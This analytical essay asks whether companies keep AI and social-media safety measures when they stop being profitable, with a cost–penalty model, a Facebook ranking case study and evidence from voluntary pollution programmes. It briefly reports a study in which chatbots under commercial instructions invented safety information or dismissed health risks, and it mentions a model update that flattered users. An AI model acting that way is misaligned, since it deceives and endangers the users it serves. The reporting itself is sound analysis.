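# Judging whether AI safety improvements last when they stop paying

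## What the question is, and why good behaviour alone cannot answer it

Companies that run chatbots and recommender systems (software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees) sometimes change their products to make them less harmful. A safety improvement is either a measurable fall in a harmful behaviour or effect of the system, or a rule or feature the company introduces to cause one. Some safety improvements cost a company money, some earn it money, and the same one can do both at different times. Regulators, customers and investors generally want to know whether a safer product will stay that way, which depends partly on what the company would do if the improvement stopped paying.

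Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, has a reputation for safety, and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits that focus with helping it win large business customers. Suppose those customers lost interest in safety, or a rival offered them a faster model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's conduct during the years when safety attracted customers is poor evidence of whether it would hold its position. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has difficulty balancing safety against commercial pressure. When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, the interviewer raised the cynic's view that putting the mission first "is all marketing". People who hold that view can agree with the company's admirers about everything it has done so far and still disagree about what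 it would do next.

A safety improvement is *incentive-contingent* if the company keeps it only while doing so serves the company's commercial interest, which includes avoiding bad publicity and penalties. It is *robust* if the company keeps it even when doing so costs something. Robustness comes in degrees, since a company that would give up 1% of its revenue for a safety feature might not give up 10%. A claim that an improvement is robust therefore needs to state the size of the cost and what keeps the improvement in place.

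The question is whether the company's decisions about safety depend on safety being profitable. Whether an AI model itself behaves worse under commercial pressure is a separate question, which researchers study by experiment. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) put commercial objectives into the instructions that a business gives a chatbot before users arrive, and found that six of eight leading models failed catastrophically in 17–41% of scenarios, for instance by inventing safety information or dismissing serious health risks. Claude Opus 4.5 had no such failures. That is good news about Opus 4.5, but it gives little reason to expect the same of the next model, because the company decides how to train it and when to retire Opus 4.5.

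### When a company keeps a safety measure

A simple rule captures most of the problem. Let c be the cost of keeping a measure: the revenue, use or speed that the company gives up by leaving it in place. Let v be what the company would pay to avoid the harm even if nobody outside would ever punish it. Let p be the penalty for dropping the measure, whether in law, sales or reputation. The company keeps the measure as long as

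c ≤ v + p.

Suppose c = 10, v = 2 and p = 12, all in millions of dollars a year. Then v + p is 14, which exceeds c, so the company keeps the measure. If the penalty falls to 5, perhaps because a lawsuit has ended or newspapers have stopped covering the issue, the sum falls to 7 and the company drops the measure, even though its concern about the harm is still 2.

An outside auditor who sees only that the measure is still in place can conclude that v + p is at least 10. A company with v = 2 and p = 12 looks the same as one with v = 14 and p = 0, though the first would abandon the measure after a modest fall in the penalty and the second would keep it with no penalty at all. To learn about v, the auditor needs estimates of c and p. The rule implies that a company that keeps the measure has v of at least c − p. If p = 12, this lower limit is −2, which is worthless. If p = 5, a company that keeps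 the measure must have v of at least 5, and one that drops it must have v below 5. Observing the company's choice is therefore informative only when the cost exceeds the penalty.

No company does this calculation so neatly, and managers disagree with each other. Also, p is an expectation, so a 10% chance of a 120 million dollar fine counts as about 12 million dollars to a company that is indifferent to risk. If managers start to think that nobody is checking, p falls even though the law hasn't changed.

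Economists drew these distinctions long before chatbots existed. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, separated three reasons for a company to act in others' interests: profit, altruism and threats from activists. Altruism corresponds to v, while profit and threats mostly enter through p. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, showed that observers struggle to tell such reasons apart because rewards and punishments "create doubt about the true motive" behind a good deed. In their model, people differ in how much they care about doing good and how much they care about money. When someone does more good than expected, an observer raises the estimate of that person's altruism by some fraction of the difference.

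Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the formula for that fraction. With no financial reward, it equals 1, and the deed fully reveals how much the person values doing good. If the two traits vary independently and by equal amounts across people, the fraction for a reward of size y is 1/(1 + y²), so it falls to a half at a reward of 1 and a tenth at a reward of 3. The model describes individuals, and a company is a group of people with a budget, so these fractions do not transfer directly to companies, though the direction of the effect probably does.

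### How far an observation should move an estimate

The auditor rarely knows v, c or p exactly and has to work with probabilities. The useful tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if the improvement is robust than if it is incentive-contingent. The auditor starts with odds, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio and gets new odds:

new odds of robustness = old odds × (probability of the observation if robust ÷ probability if incentive-contingent).

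The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The starting point is even odds, a probability of 0.5 that the improvement is robust.

| What the auditor sees | Probability if robust | Probability if incentive-contingent | Likelihood ratio | New probability of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the measure while it pays | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| The company keeps the measure at a cost | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
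| The company drops the measure at a cost | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

If a company keeps the measure while it is profitable, the estimate rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, because both kinds of company would do that. (The probabilities are below 1 because companies also lose features by accident, in redesigns or when the responsible staff leave.) If the company keeps the measure when it costs money, the estimate rises to 0.82, and if it drops the measure then, the estimate falls to 0.11.

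A long record of good behaviour helps less with this than one might hope. If each profitable quarter were an independent observation, the auditor would need 28 of them, or seven years, to match one observation of the company keeping the measure at a cost. The real number would be higher, because the same incentive explains every quarter. The quarters are therefore not independent, and the twentieth adds almost nothing to the first nineteen.

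The result also depends on how well the auditor can establish that the measure really cost the company money. An incentive-contingent company might keep an unprofitable measure for a while out of inertia, or because nobody has noticed what it costs. If the auditor thinks this is likely and raises the probability in the second row from 0.2 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.8 and the new probability is 0.64 instead of 0.82.

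### What can hold an improvement in place

When a company does keep a measure at a cost to its revenue, there are three likely explanations, and they fail in different circumstances.

One is the company's values, v in the rule: its leaders or staff care about the harm and will pay to avoid it. These values can disappear with a change of chief executive or owner, and a company in financial trouble may be unable to act on them.

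Another is an outside rule, such as a statute, a court order or a regulator's requirement, which works through p. Its strength depends on enforcement. In October 2026 a White House task force declared that AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties. Until penalties exist, such an obligation adds to p mainly through embarrassment and the prospect of stricter rules.

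Outside rules don't quite fit the definitions. A fine is a penalty, so an improvement that only a fine protects is contingent on the fine, yet it may still outlast any fall in customer demand. Such an improvement is best described as robust to a stated loss of revenue while a named law stays in force, so that the reader knows which conditions to watch.

The remaining explanation is technical difficulty. If undoing an improvement is slow or expensive, the company saves less by dropping it. In the example where v + p had fallen to 7, suppose that removal would cost 4 million a year, spread over the life of the product. The net saving is then 6 rather than 10. That is less than 7, so the company keeps the measure. Relying on this difficulty to preserve the safeguards in today's models would be unwise. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reported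 that a startup was offering a version of a Chinese lab's freely downloadable model, with many of the usual safeguards removed, about a month after the original came out. A developer would presumably find it even easier to undo its own work.

### Whether motive matters

An objector may say that motive is irrelevant because, if the incentive lasts, the improvement lasts too, and the people it protects have no reason to care why. Immanuel Kant gives the example, reproduced in Higher Philosophy's *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*, of a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same as everyone else. Duty requires this, but he may do so only to avoid losing trade. The customer gets honest service either way. The philosopher Velleman compares two shopkeepers, one who gives correct change to attract customers and another who would like to cheat but refrains solely because it is forbidden.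 For Kant, only the second shopkeeper's act has moral worth. A customer counting the change could not tell the two apart, and might reasonably ask why moral worth matters.

The commercial version of the objection is that demand for safety is permanent. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in an interview summarised in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives this some theoretical support. It models a market in which one AI developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking costs the agency money. Either the developer or the agencies can make such accidents rarer by spending more on safety training. Although no one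 in the model is altruistic, competition generally pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit.

The developer, by contrast, earns from safety only through the access fees it negotiates. These fees do not fully compensate it for the benefit of safety, so it may spend too little on it. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. This assumption excludes the hardest cases for an auditor, in which people use a safer product less.

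The market argument is most convincing when the harm falls on a paying customer who notices it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed, hard to trace, or fall on third parties, such as people whose likenesses appear in fake intimate images. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that the market or the fear of costly regulation may create a profit motive for safety, but warns that fierce competition can distort how companies weigh these incentives.

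A more direct reply is that even if motive has no value in itself, the auditor wants to know about v because v is what remains when p falls. If the only rival shop in town closes, Velleman's two shopkeepers may start to give different change. The dispute therefore depends on whether the incentives are durable, and their record is not encouraging.

Advertisers are a good test, because for years they were social media companies' main commercial reason to moderate content. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022 and handed much of its moderation to users. Of its 100 biggest advertisers that year, 72 had left by September 2024, according to Sensor Tower figures in Digiday's *In wake of Meta moderation shift, advertisers have accepted new status quo*. Within months some were coming back, although X's policies had barely changed. Gizmodo's *Advertisers Finally Return to X*, citing Bloomberg, attributed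 the return to advertisers' hopes of winning favour with the Trump administration, and quoted a projection that X's US advertising sales would rise 17.5% in a year. According to Digiday's *‘More focused on advertising than ever before’*, X's advertising chief later claimed that nearly all of the top 100 had returned, but gave no dollar figures.

When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, loosened its moderation rules in early 2025, Digiday found no advertiser boycott. At one agency, a single client paused its spending. The comparison with X is rough, because Digiday interviewed only a handful of agencies and Meta depends less than X on big brands. Still, companies that used X's loss of advertisers to predict the penalty for weaker moderation would have badly overestimated it.

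Government then weakened this incentive further. Advertisers had coordinated their safety standards through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which a trade body's members founded in 2019 (Engadget, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*). The alliance dissolved in August 2024 after a congressional investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the large advertising agencies had colluded to impose a common "Brand Safety Floor". By 2026, FTC orders barred all six of the biggest agencies from agreeing on shared brand safety standards. An individual brand can still leave a platform, but a single departure costs the platform much less than a coordinated one. According to the law firm Proskauer, the FTC's complaint quotes trade association executives who planned in late 2024 to wait and see "where the political chips fall".

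Political pressure on AI companies has changed faster. In June 2026, soon after backing away from an earlier draft order, President Trump asked developers to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described this as a break with a hands-off approach. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The administration had also asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, but it had dropped that request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

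Publicity can be just as brief. In April 2025, while users were complaining loudly, OpenAI withdrew within days an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and Facebook switched off many of its 2020 election measures after the vote. A single company can face several of these shifts at once. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic weakened a safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, released it after all and filed to sell shares to the public, and that the White House then shut down its flagship models. We cannot tell from this timeline which pressure produced which decision, but it does show how little time an auditor may have before the values of c and p are out of date. In July, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review had found that the leading AI companies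 had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

Most of the American policy changes of 2026 raised the penalty for neglecting safety, which supports the objection, and some of them may last. But the administration moved from a hands-off policy to requests for early access and audits in a few months, and it could move back as quickly. Much of what it has obtained is also voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

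## Stating the improvement and what it costs or earns the company

The safety auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire will need a claim they can test. "Facebook made its News Feed healthier in 2018" is too vague, because almost any result fits some meaning of "healthier". Auditors can show that a claim is false only if it specifies the behaviour that changed, the product and version, the measure used, and the date the change took effect.

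A usable claim would be that since September 2020 the formula that ranks posts in Facebook's News Feed has given no weight to the "angry" reaction in any country, and that users have seen less misinformation than a random group who stayed on the old formula. The auditor should check both parts, because either can fail without the other. An engineer might restore the weight in one country, or misinformation might come back by some other route while the weight stays at zero.

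Identifying the version takes more care with chatbots, because a developer can retrain the model, or rewrite the instructions it receives before each conversation, without changing the product's name. An auditor who doesn't record both the model version and the instructions may later compare two different products and mistake the difference for a change of policy.

### Listing the interests

The next step is to list every commercial interest that the improvement serves or harms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on the experience of people who work on ranking at large platforms, lists keeping users as one reason to promote quality, along with advertisers, regulators, app stores, the media and ethics. For an AI company, the list should also include business customers, lawsuits and recruitment.

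Each entry needs a direction, a size and a date. Engagement, or how much people use the product, is usually the largest entry. Facebook's owner has warned investors for years that a fall in engagement could significantly harm its revenue (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*).

Some interests work both for and against an improvement and need two entries. Advertisers pay for attention, which gives a platform a reason to show whatever holds it, but they also dislike appearing beside abuse. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, relied on that dislike in an October 2021 note to staff, printed in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* (2021). He called it illogical to think that Facebook would promote angry content for profit when advertisers keep asking not to appear near it.

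The date matters because an interest cannot explain a decision made before that interest existed. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of internal documents and filed eight complaints with the US securities regulator, each alleging that the company had misled investors (Just Security describes them). Those complaints may have given Facebook a reason to keep its safety measures after 2021, but they had no effect on what it did in 2018.

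The size of each cost or gain is harder to estimate. For business customers, sales records may show which contracts depended on safety. For lawsuits and regulation, the auditor can use the expected penalty. Effects on recruitment can rarely be priced, though resignations and declined job offers that mention safety give a rough idea. The auditor should also avoid counting the same money twice. For example, if a platform sells fewer advertisements because people visit less, the lost visits and lost advertising revenue are a single loss.

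### Estimating the cost from experiments

Large platforms already measure the cost of most changes with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product. The cost in engagement is simply

(average use with the measure − average use without it) ÷ average use without it.

If people make 19.9 visits a month with the measure and 20 without it, the measure reduces visits by 0.5%. To turn this into money, the auditor has to know what the lost use was worth. An average can mislead, because an hour spent on one part of a product may earn much more than an hour on another.

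Most A/B tests end after a few weeks. To see slower effects, companies keep a small random group, called a holdout, on the old version for months or years. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout", a random group of users whose feeds Facebook ranked with fewer of its quality measures. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that when an experiment switched off safety measures for some users, they saw more misinformation and more shocking content. A holdout like Facebook's shows what all the missing measures together cost or earn the company. To find out what one measure costs or earns, the company needs a holdout that lacks only that measure.

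Short tests can get even the direction of the long-run effect wrong. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. A company that stopped the test at three weeks would have recorded a loss of watch time from a change that eventually increased it. This pattern seems to be common. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that many of the participating practitioners found that higher-quality posts attracted less engagement at first, but that participants generally believed many quality measures made users more likely to stay.

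*Evaluating for the long term* gives a useful figure for the delay. Changes in ranking can take about a month to show half of their eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady rate, then after t months a test shows

long-run effect × (1 − 2^(−t)).

A two-week test would show a little over a quarter of the final effect, a one-month test half, and a three-month test 88%. A measure that will eventually reduce daily users by 1% would therefore show a drop of only 0.5% after a month. The curve is only a rough guide, and it cannot describe a case like YouTube's, where an early loss became a gain.

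If customers decide whether to renew a chatbot subscription every 30 days, a two-week test misses many of those decisions, which makes it harder to estimate how a change affects revenue. Practitioners disagree about novelty, the tendency of users to react to a change just because it is new. One platform discards the first few days of data for this reason, while some of its peers think novelty seldom changes the decision they make from a test.

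Auditors without access to experiments can't reliably judge how a safety improvement affects engagement by checking whether the higher-quality posts users saw got fewer comments. A feed that ranks on both quality and predicted engagement mostly shows posts that score well on at least one, so the low-quality posts it shows tend to be unusually engaging. The comparison can therefore overstate what the company loses by improving safety.

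A measure's actual cost can also differ from what managers expected. The rule c ≤ v + p compares the cost (c) with the company's own concern (v) plus the outside penalty (p), and managers can only apply it using their own estimate of the cost. If they refuse a measure because a three-week test made it look expensive, their refusal is evidence about their values, even if the measure would have made money.

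### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a metric it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, lists the points each interaction earned: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Facebook then ranked posts to raise the total.

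Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. So 100 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 significant comments between members of a group came to (100 + 50 + 300) × 0.5 = 225 points. The 10 comments added three times as many points as the 100 likes, even if the comments were insults.

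Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, writing that he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. He cited research suggesting that contact with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had set out this research a month earlier. In one experiment, stressed students scrolled for five minutes through either their own Facebook profile or a stranger's, and those who looked at their own felt better about themselves. Because the experiment compared two ways of using Facebook, it gives no reason to think that either is better than closing the app.

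According to internal memos, another motive was staff's fear that users might eventually leave altogether. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

The commercial case wasn't entirely secret, though. WGBH (2018) noted that Zuckerberg had also told investors that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively watching. He didn't say, at least in the announcement, how worried the company was about the decline.

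On Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call* he said that updates to reduce passive video had already cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That is roughly two minutes per daily user. The updates also contributed to a fall of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada, less than 0.4% of the total there. These figures date from the last months of 2017, before the main ranking change, so they don't include its effects.

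Fewer hours did not necessarily mean less revenue, however. On the same call, Facebook's finance chief, David Wehner, explained that passive video earned less per hour than other use. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, said that the effect on revenue was "certainly not clearly negative", though she denied that revenue was the reason for the change. Facebook (2018) reported that quarterly revenue had risen 47% in a year. An auditor can learn little from that figure, because revenue might have risen by 46% or 50% without the changes. Only a comparison with users on the old version could show their effect.

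Facebook made such comparisons later. Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, as the company predicted, but that the fall in comments had slowed and daily use had mostly improved. Metz quotes a November 2019 staff note that describes the metric as "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including revenue and time spent on the News Feed. The two accounts differ on time spent, perhaps because time in the News Feed can rise while total time on Facebook falls. They agree on daily use, which mattered more to the company.

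The list of interests for the 2018 change then looks something like this:

| Interest | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | Harmed | About 5%, from the earlier video changes | Late 2017 |
| Comments and other interaction | Served | Decline slowed | 2018 |
| Daily use | Mostly served | Amount unknown; fell among Android users in India | 2018 |
| Advertising revenue | Probably served | Amount unknown | 2018 |
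| Publishers | Harmed | Traffic down 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart | First half of 2018 |
| Politics and regulation | Mixed | Unknown; pressure over Russian interference, but also Republican complaints about reach | 2018 |
| Lawsuits | Unclear | Unknown | Complaints in 2021 |
| Recruitment | Probably served | Unknown | 2018 |

In his 2021 note, Zuckerberg asked whether a company focused on profits over people would have made this change. It might well have. If daily use and revenue rose, c was zero or negative, and a company indifferent to its users' well-being would have done the same.

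The India case is more informative. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They judged that the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, which Zuckerberg had called a threat to personal connection. By the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" of this kind. An auditor whose claim said only "Facebook now puts friends before video" would have missed this change.

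The claim also needs a date for checking it again. A federal court found in November 2025 that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content, SpaceDaily reported. They mostly watched short videos recommended by an algorithm. Competition from TikTok may explain much of this, but whatever protected the priority Facebook gave friends' content in 2018 was too weak to withstand it.

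The 2018 change may have made the harm worse. Staff found that publishers and political parties had moved towards outrage because it produced comments and reshares. One Polish party told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. The three tests Facebook ran on subsets of users before the launch could hardly have revealed this problem, because a publisher has little reason to rewrite its posts until the ranking changes for the whole network.

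### Three repairs and their prices

Facebook staff proposed several ways to reduce this harm. Three of them differed in cost, so we can partly infer from Facebook's decisions on them how much it was willing to pay.

The cheapest change for Facebook was to stop counting the angry reaction. Facebook began valuing every emoji reaction at five likes in 2017, then cut that to four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

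The low cost is not surprising. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points a click, angry reactions would have made up under 2% of the points from these three sources.

Because c was about zero, keeping the zero weight shows only that v + p was not negative. The earlier delay doesn't show how much engagement the company would have given up for the change. Managers had turned down similar proposals in 2019, but the reported objections had nothing to do with engagement. A staff member later attributed one refusal to a reluctance to distinguish between emotions, and colleagues had argued that anger might be essential to protest movements.

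Publicity did influence the final choice. According to Metz, the proposal to use zero rather than half a point followed a discussion with the communications department about which would be more "externally defendable". That suggests p affected at least the last half point.

The other two repairs concerned reshares. Facebook's formula boosted a post if it predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. Staff called this "downstream MSI". Early tests showed that reducing the boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for its cost. The change affected only part of the feed, and it came in an election year and at the start of a pandemic, when false claims about voting or disease were especially likely to bring bad publicity. Both c and p were therefore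 favourable.

The integrity team, which worked on harmful content, then asked to remove the boost for all posts. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, gives the reasons. The software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. Removing the boost from every post would cover the ones the software missed, and nobody would have to judge posts individually. Staff planned a one-month test in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States, with 3% of users receiving one of three repairs and 1% serving as a control group. They would measure inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as growth, including MSI and the number of sessions. Given the half-life above, only about half of any eventual effect on daily use would appear within a month.

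Anna Stepanov, who led the team, presented the broader fix to Zuckerberg. In April 2020 she wrote that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Changes were already under way in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where less advertising revenue was presumably at stake.

| Repair | Known cost | Decision | What it implies |
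|---|---|---|---|
| Angry reaction set to zero | No loss of activity | Adopted, September 2020 | v + p is at least about zero |
| Reshare boost removed for civic and health posts | No figure | Adopted, spring 2020 | v + p is at least the unknown cost |
| Reshare boost removed for all posts | No figure | Refused if the loss was "material", April 2020 | v + p is below a "material" loss |

The last row is the most useful because it gives an upper limit. If p cannot be negative, v must also be below a "material" loss. No number is attached to "material", but Facebook's 2020 revenue of $86 billion gives a sense of scale. Suppose revenue moved in proportion to interaction. If a 1% loss counted as material, Facebook was willing to pay less than $860 million a year for the wider repair. If a 0.1% loss did, the limit was $86 million. Neither figure can be applied to the civic and health repair, because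 the company and the newspapers may have cared more about false medical advice than about false posts in general.

A defender of Facebook could say that this reading assumes its conclusion. If MSI measured interactions that were good for people, a fall in MSI hurt users as well as the company, and Zuckerberg was weighing one benefit to users against another. Fortune (2021) reported that he made a similar argument to investors in October 2021, saying that such questions were "not primarily about our business" but about balancing social values. The metric had some basis in what users wanted, because Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people about which interactions they found meaningful.

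The defence is weaker for 2020 than for 2018. Facebook had also set the weights partly by estimating how many more posts people would write if they received more likes or comments. By the summer of 2018, repeated surveys had found that many users thought their feeds had worsened. In early 2019 the ranking team judged the metric as a growth measure, concluding that it "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". By the time of Stepanov's briefing, MSI was probably closer to a measure of engagement than of well-being, though it was never purely one or the other.

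In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the drawbacks of engagement-based ranking outweighed its benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. By then the company had faced criticism over the Capitol riot, and surveys had found that users wanted less politics. So p had risen and c had probably fallen. The decision would therefore have made sense at the old v.

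### How far to trust the press accounts

Nearly all of this comes from documents that Haugen chose to copy and journalists chose to quote. Facebook disputed this account. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company had already considered likes, comments and shares. She also said it had tested several versions before launch. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Backstrom said that people will find ways to exploit any such system, and that this was why the company had an integrity team.

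Some outside critics also thought the reporting was unfair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Washington Post's headline on Merrill and Oremus's article mentioned five points for anger and one for a like, but hid that "love" also got five. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. It also argued that reactions are a stronger sign of interest than likes because they are rarer.

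These are good objections to the claim that Facebook set out to promote anger. They matter less for judging what the repair cost the company, because Techdirt does not dispute that setting the weight to zero reduced misinformation without reducing activity. Techdirt's chronology is also unreliable. It says Facebook cut only the angry reaction's weight in 2018, whereas Merrill and Oremus report that the company cut the weights of all the reactions equally. The difference matters to an auditor because a cut aimed at anger would be a safety measure, while an equal cut to every reaction might just be tuning.

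The news industry also had a stake in the story. Publishers lost traffic because of the 2018 change, and the Journal's owner had a commercial agreement to supply Facebook with news, which the article disclosed. The key sentence about a "material tradeoff" is Stepanov's account of what Zuckerberg said, not a transcript. It is still better evidence than a public statement, because she was telling colleagues which projects they could pursue and had little reason to make him sound more commercial than he was.

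An auditor with access to Facebook's records could improve on this analysis by asking for the results of the month-long reshare test and for examples of losses that ranking teams had treated as material. If the wider repair reduced sessions by 0.05% and Facebook still refused it, the upper limit on v would be far lower than in the illustration above.

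## Setting a starting estimate from the record of voluntary commitments

An auditor with a testable claim and a rough cost estimate still needs a starting probability. In the invented example earlier, seeing the company keep a measure at a cost raised the auditor's estimate from 50% to 82%. With the same evidence, an auditor who started at 25% would end at 60%, and one who started at 10% would end at only 33%.

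The natural starting estimate is the base rate, meaning how often similar promises or improvements have lasted. The auditor should settle on it before looking closely at the company, because it is hard to choose comparison cases impartially after a week with a likeable safety team or its embittered former members.

Deciding which cases are similar takes judgement. AI companies' own safety promises are the closest match, but most date from 2023 or later and few have outlived the circumstances that produced them. Including corporate promises of every kind would give a far larger group, but many of those pledges cost nothing or could not be checked. A reasonable compromise is to use voluntary programmes in which companies promised to reduce a harm to other people and outsiders could measure the result. Most of the good evidence concerns pollution, because large American factories have had to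 report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987, whether or not they have promised anything.

A useful study compares members with similar companies that didn't join, since emissions may be falling at both. Ideally, it also follows the companies after the original pressure has eased. Very few studies do both.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The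 association expelled nobody for falling short during the programme's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, about a third of them owned by members of the industry's voluntary program. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it hurt.

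Later estimates, for 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, are less favourable. They use facts that predict membership but should not affect pollution directly, such as whether a company belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. By these estimates, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4% a year.

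Over the period King and Lenox studied, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction since joining, even though non-members were doing at least as well. An AI company that reports fewer harmful answers since signing a pledge may be in the same position if every developer's models have improved.

However, the industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 than before, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had stayed out. If that attention led those companies to improve, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit.

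### The 33/50 programme and its afterlife

In 1991 the EPA began asking companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It imposed no penalty for refusing, missing the targets or dropping out. Roughly 1,300 companies agreed, and according to the EPA, emissions reached the 50% target a year early.

The baseline made this result look better than it was, because companies could claim credit for cuts they had made before the programme existed. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) note in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* that researchers who found little difference between participants and other companies gave this as the main reason.

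Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) looked at 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the program. The plants that had also made their own commitments did no better than the rest. The main advantage of this design is that it removes the effect of the good publicity a whole company earns by joining. But it could also hide a real effect, because a company that had promised to cut its total emissions might have done so at plants that had signed nothing. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) used records of which individual plants took part and found that participants cut their emissions significantly faster than non-participants.

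The most valuable feature of 33/50 for an auditor is that it ended. After 1995 the EPA no longer handed out certificates or praise to participants, so a company that had cut emissions only for the recognition had less reason to continue. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, traced about 20,000 plants until 2013. They measured how far participants' emissions had fallen, compared with those of non-participants, since the years just before the programme:

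| Period | Participants' emissions, relative to non-participants |
|---|---|
| During the programme, 1991–1995 | 25% lower |
| 1996–2004 | 33% lower |
| 2005–2013 | 28% lower |

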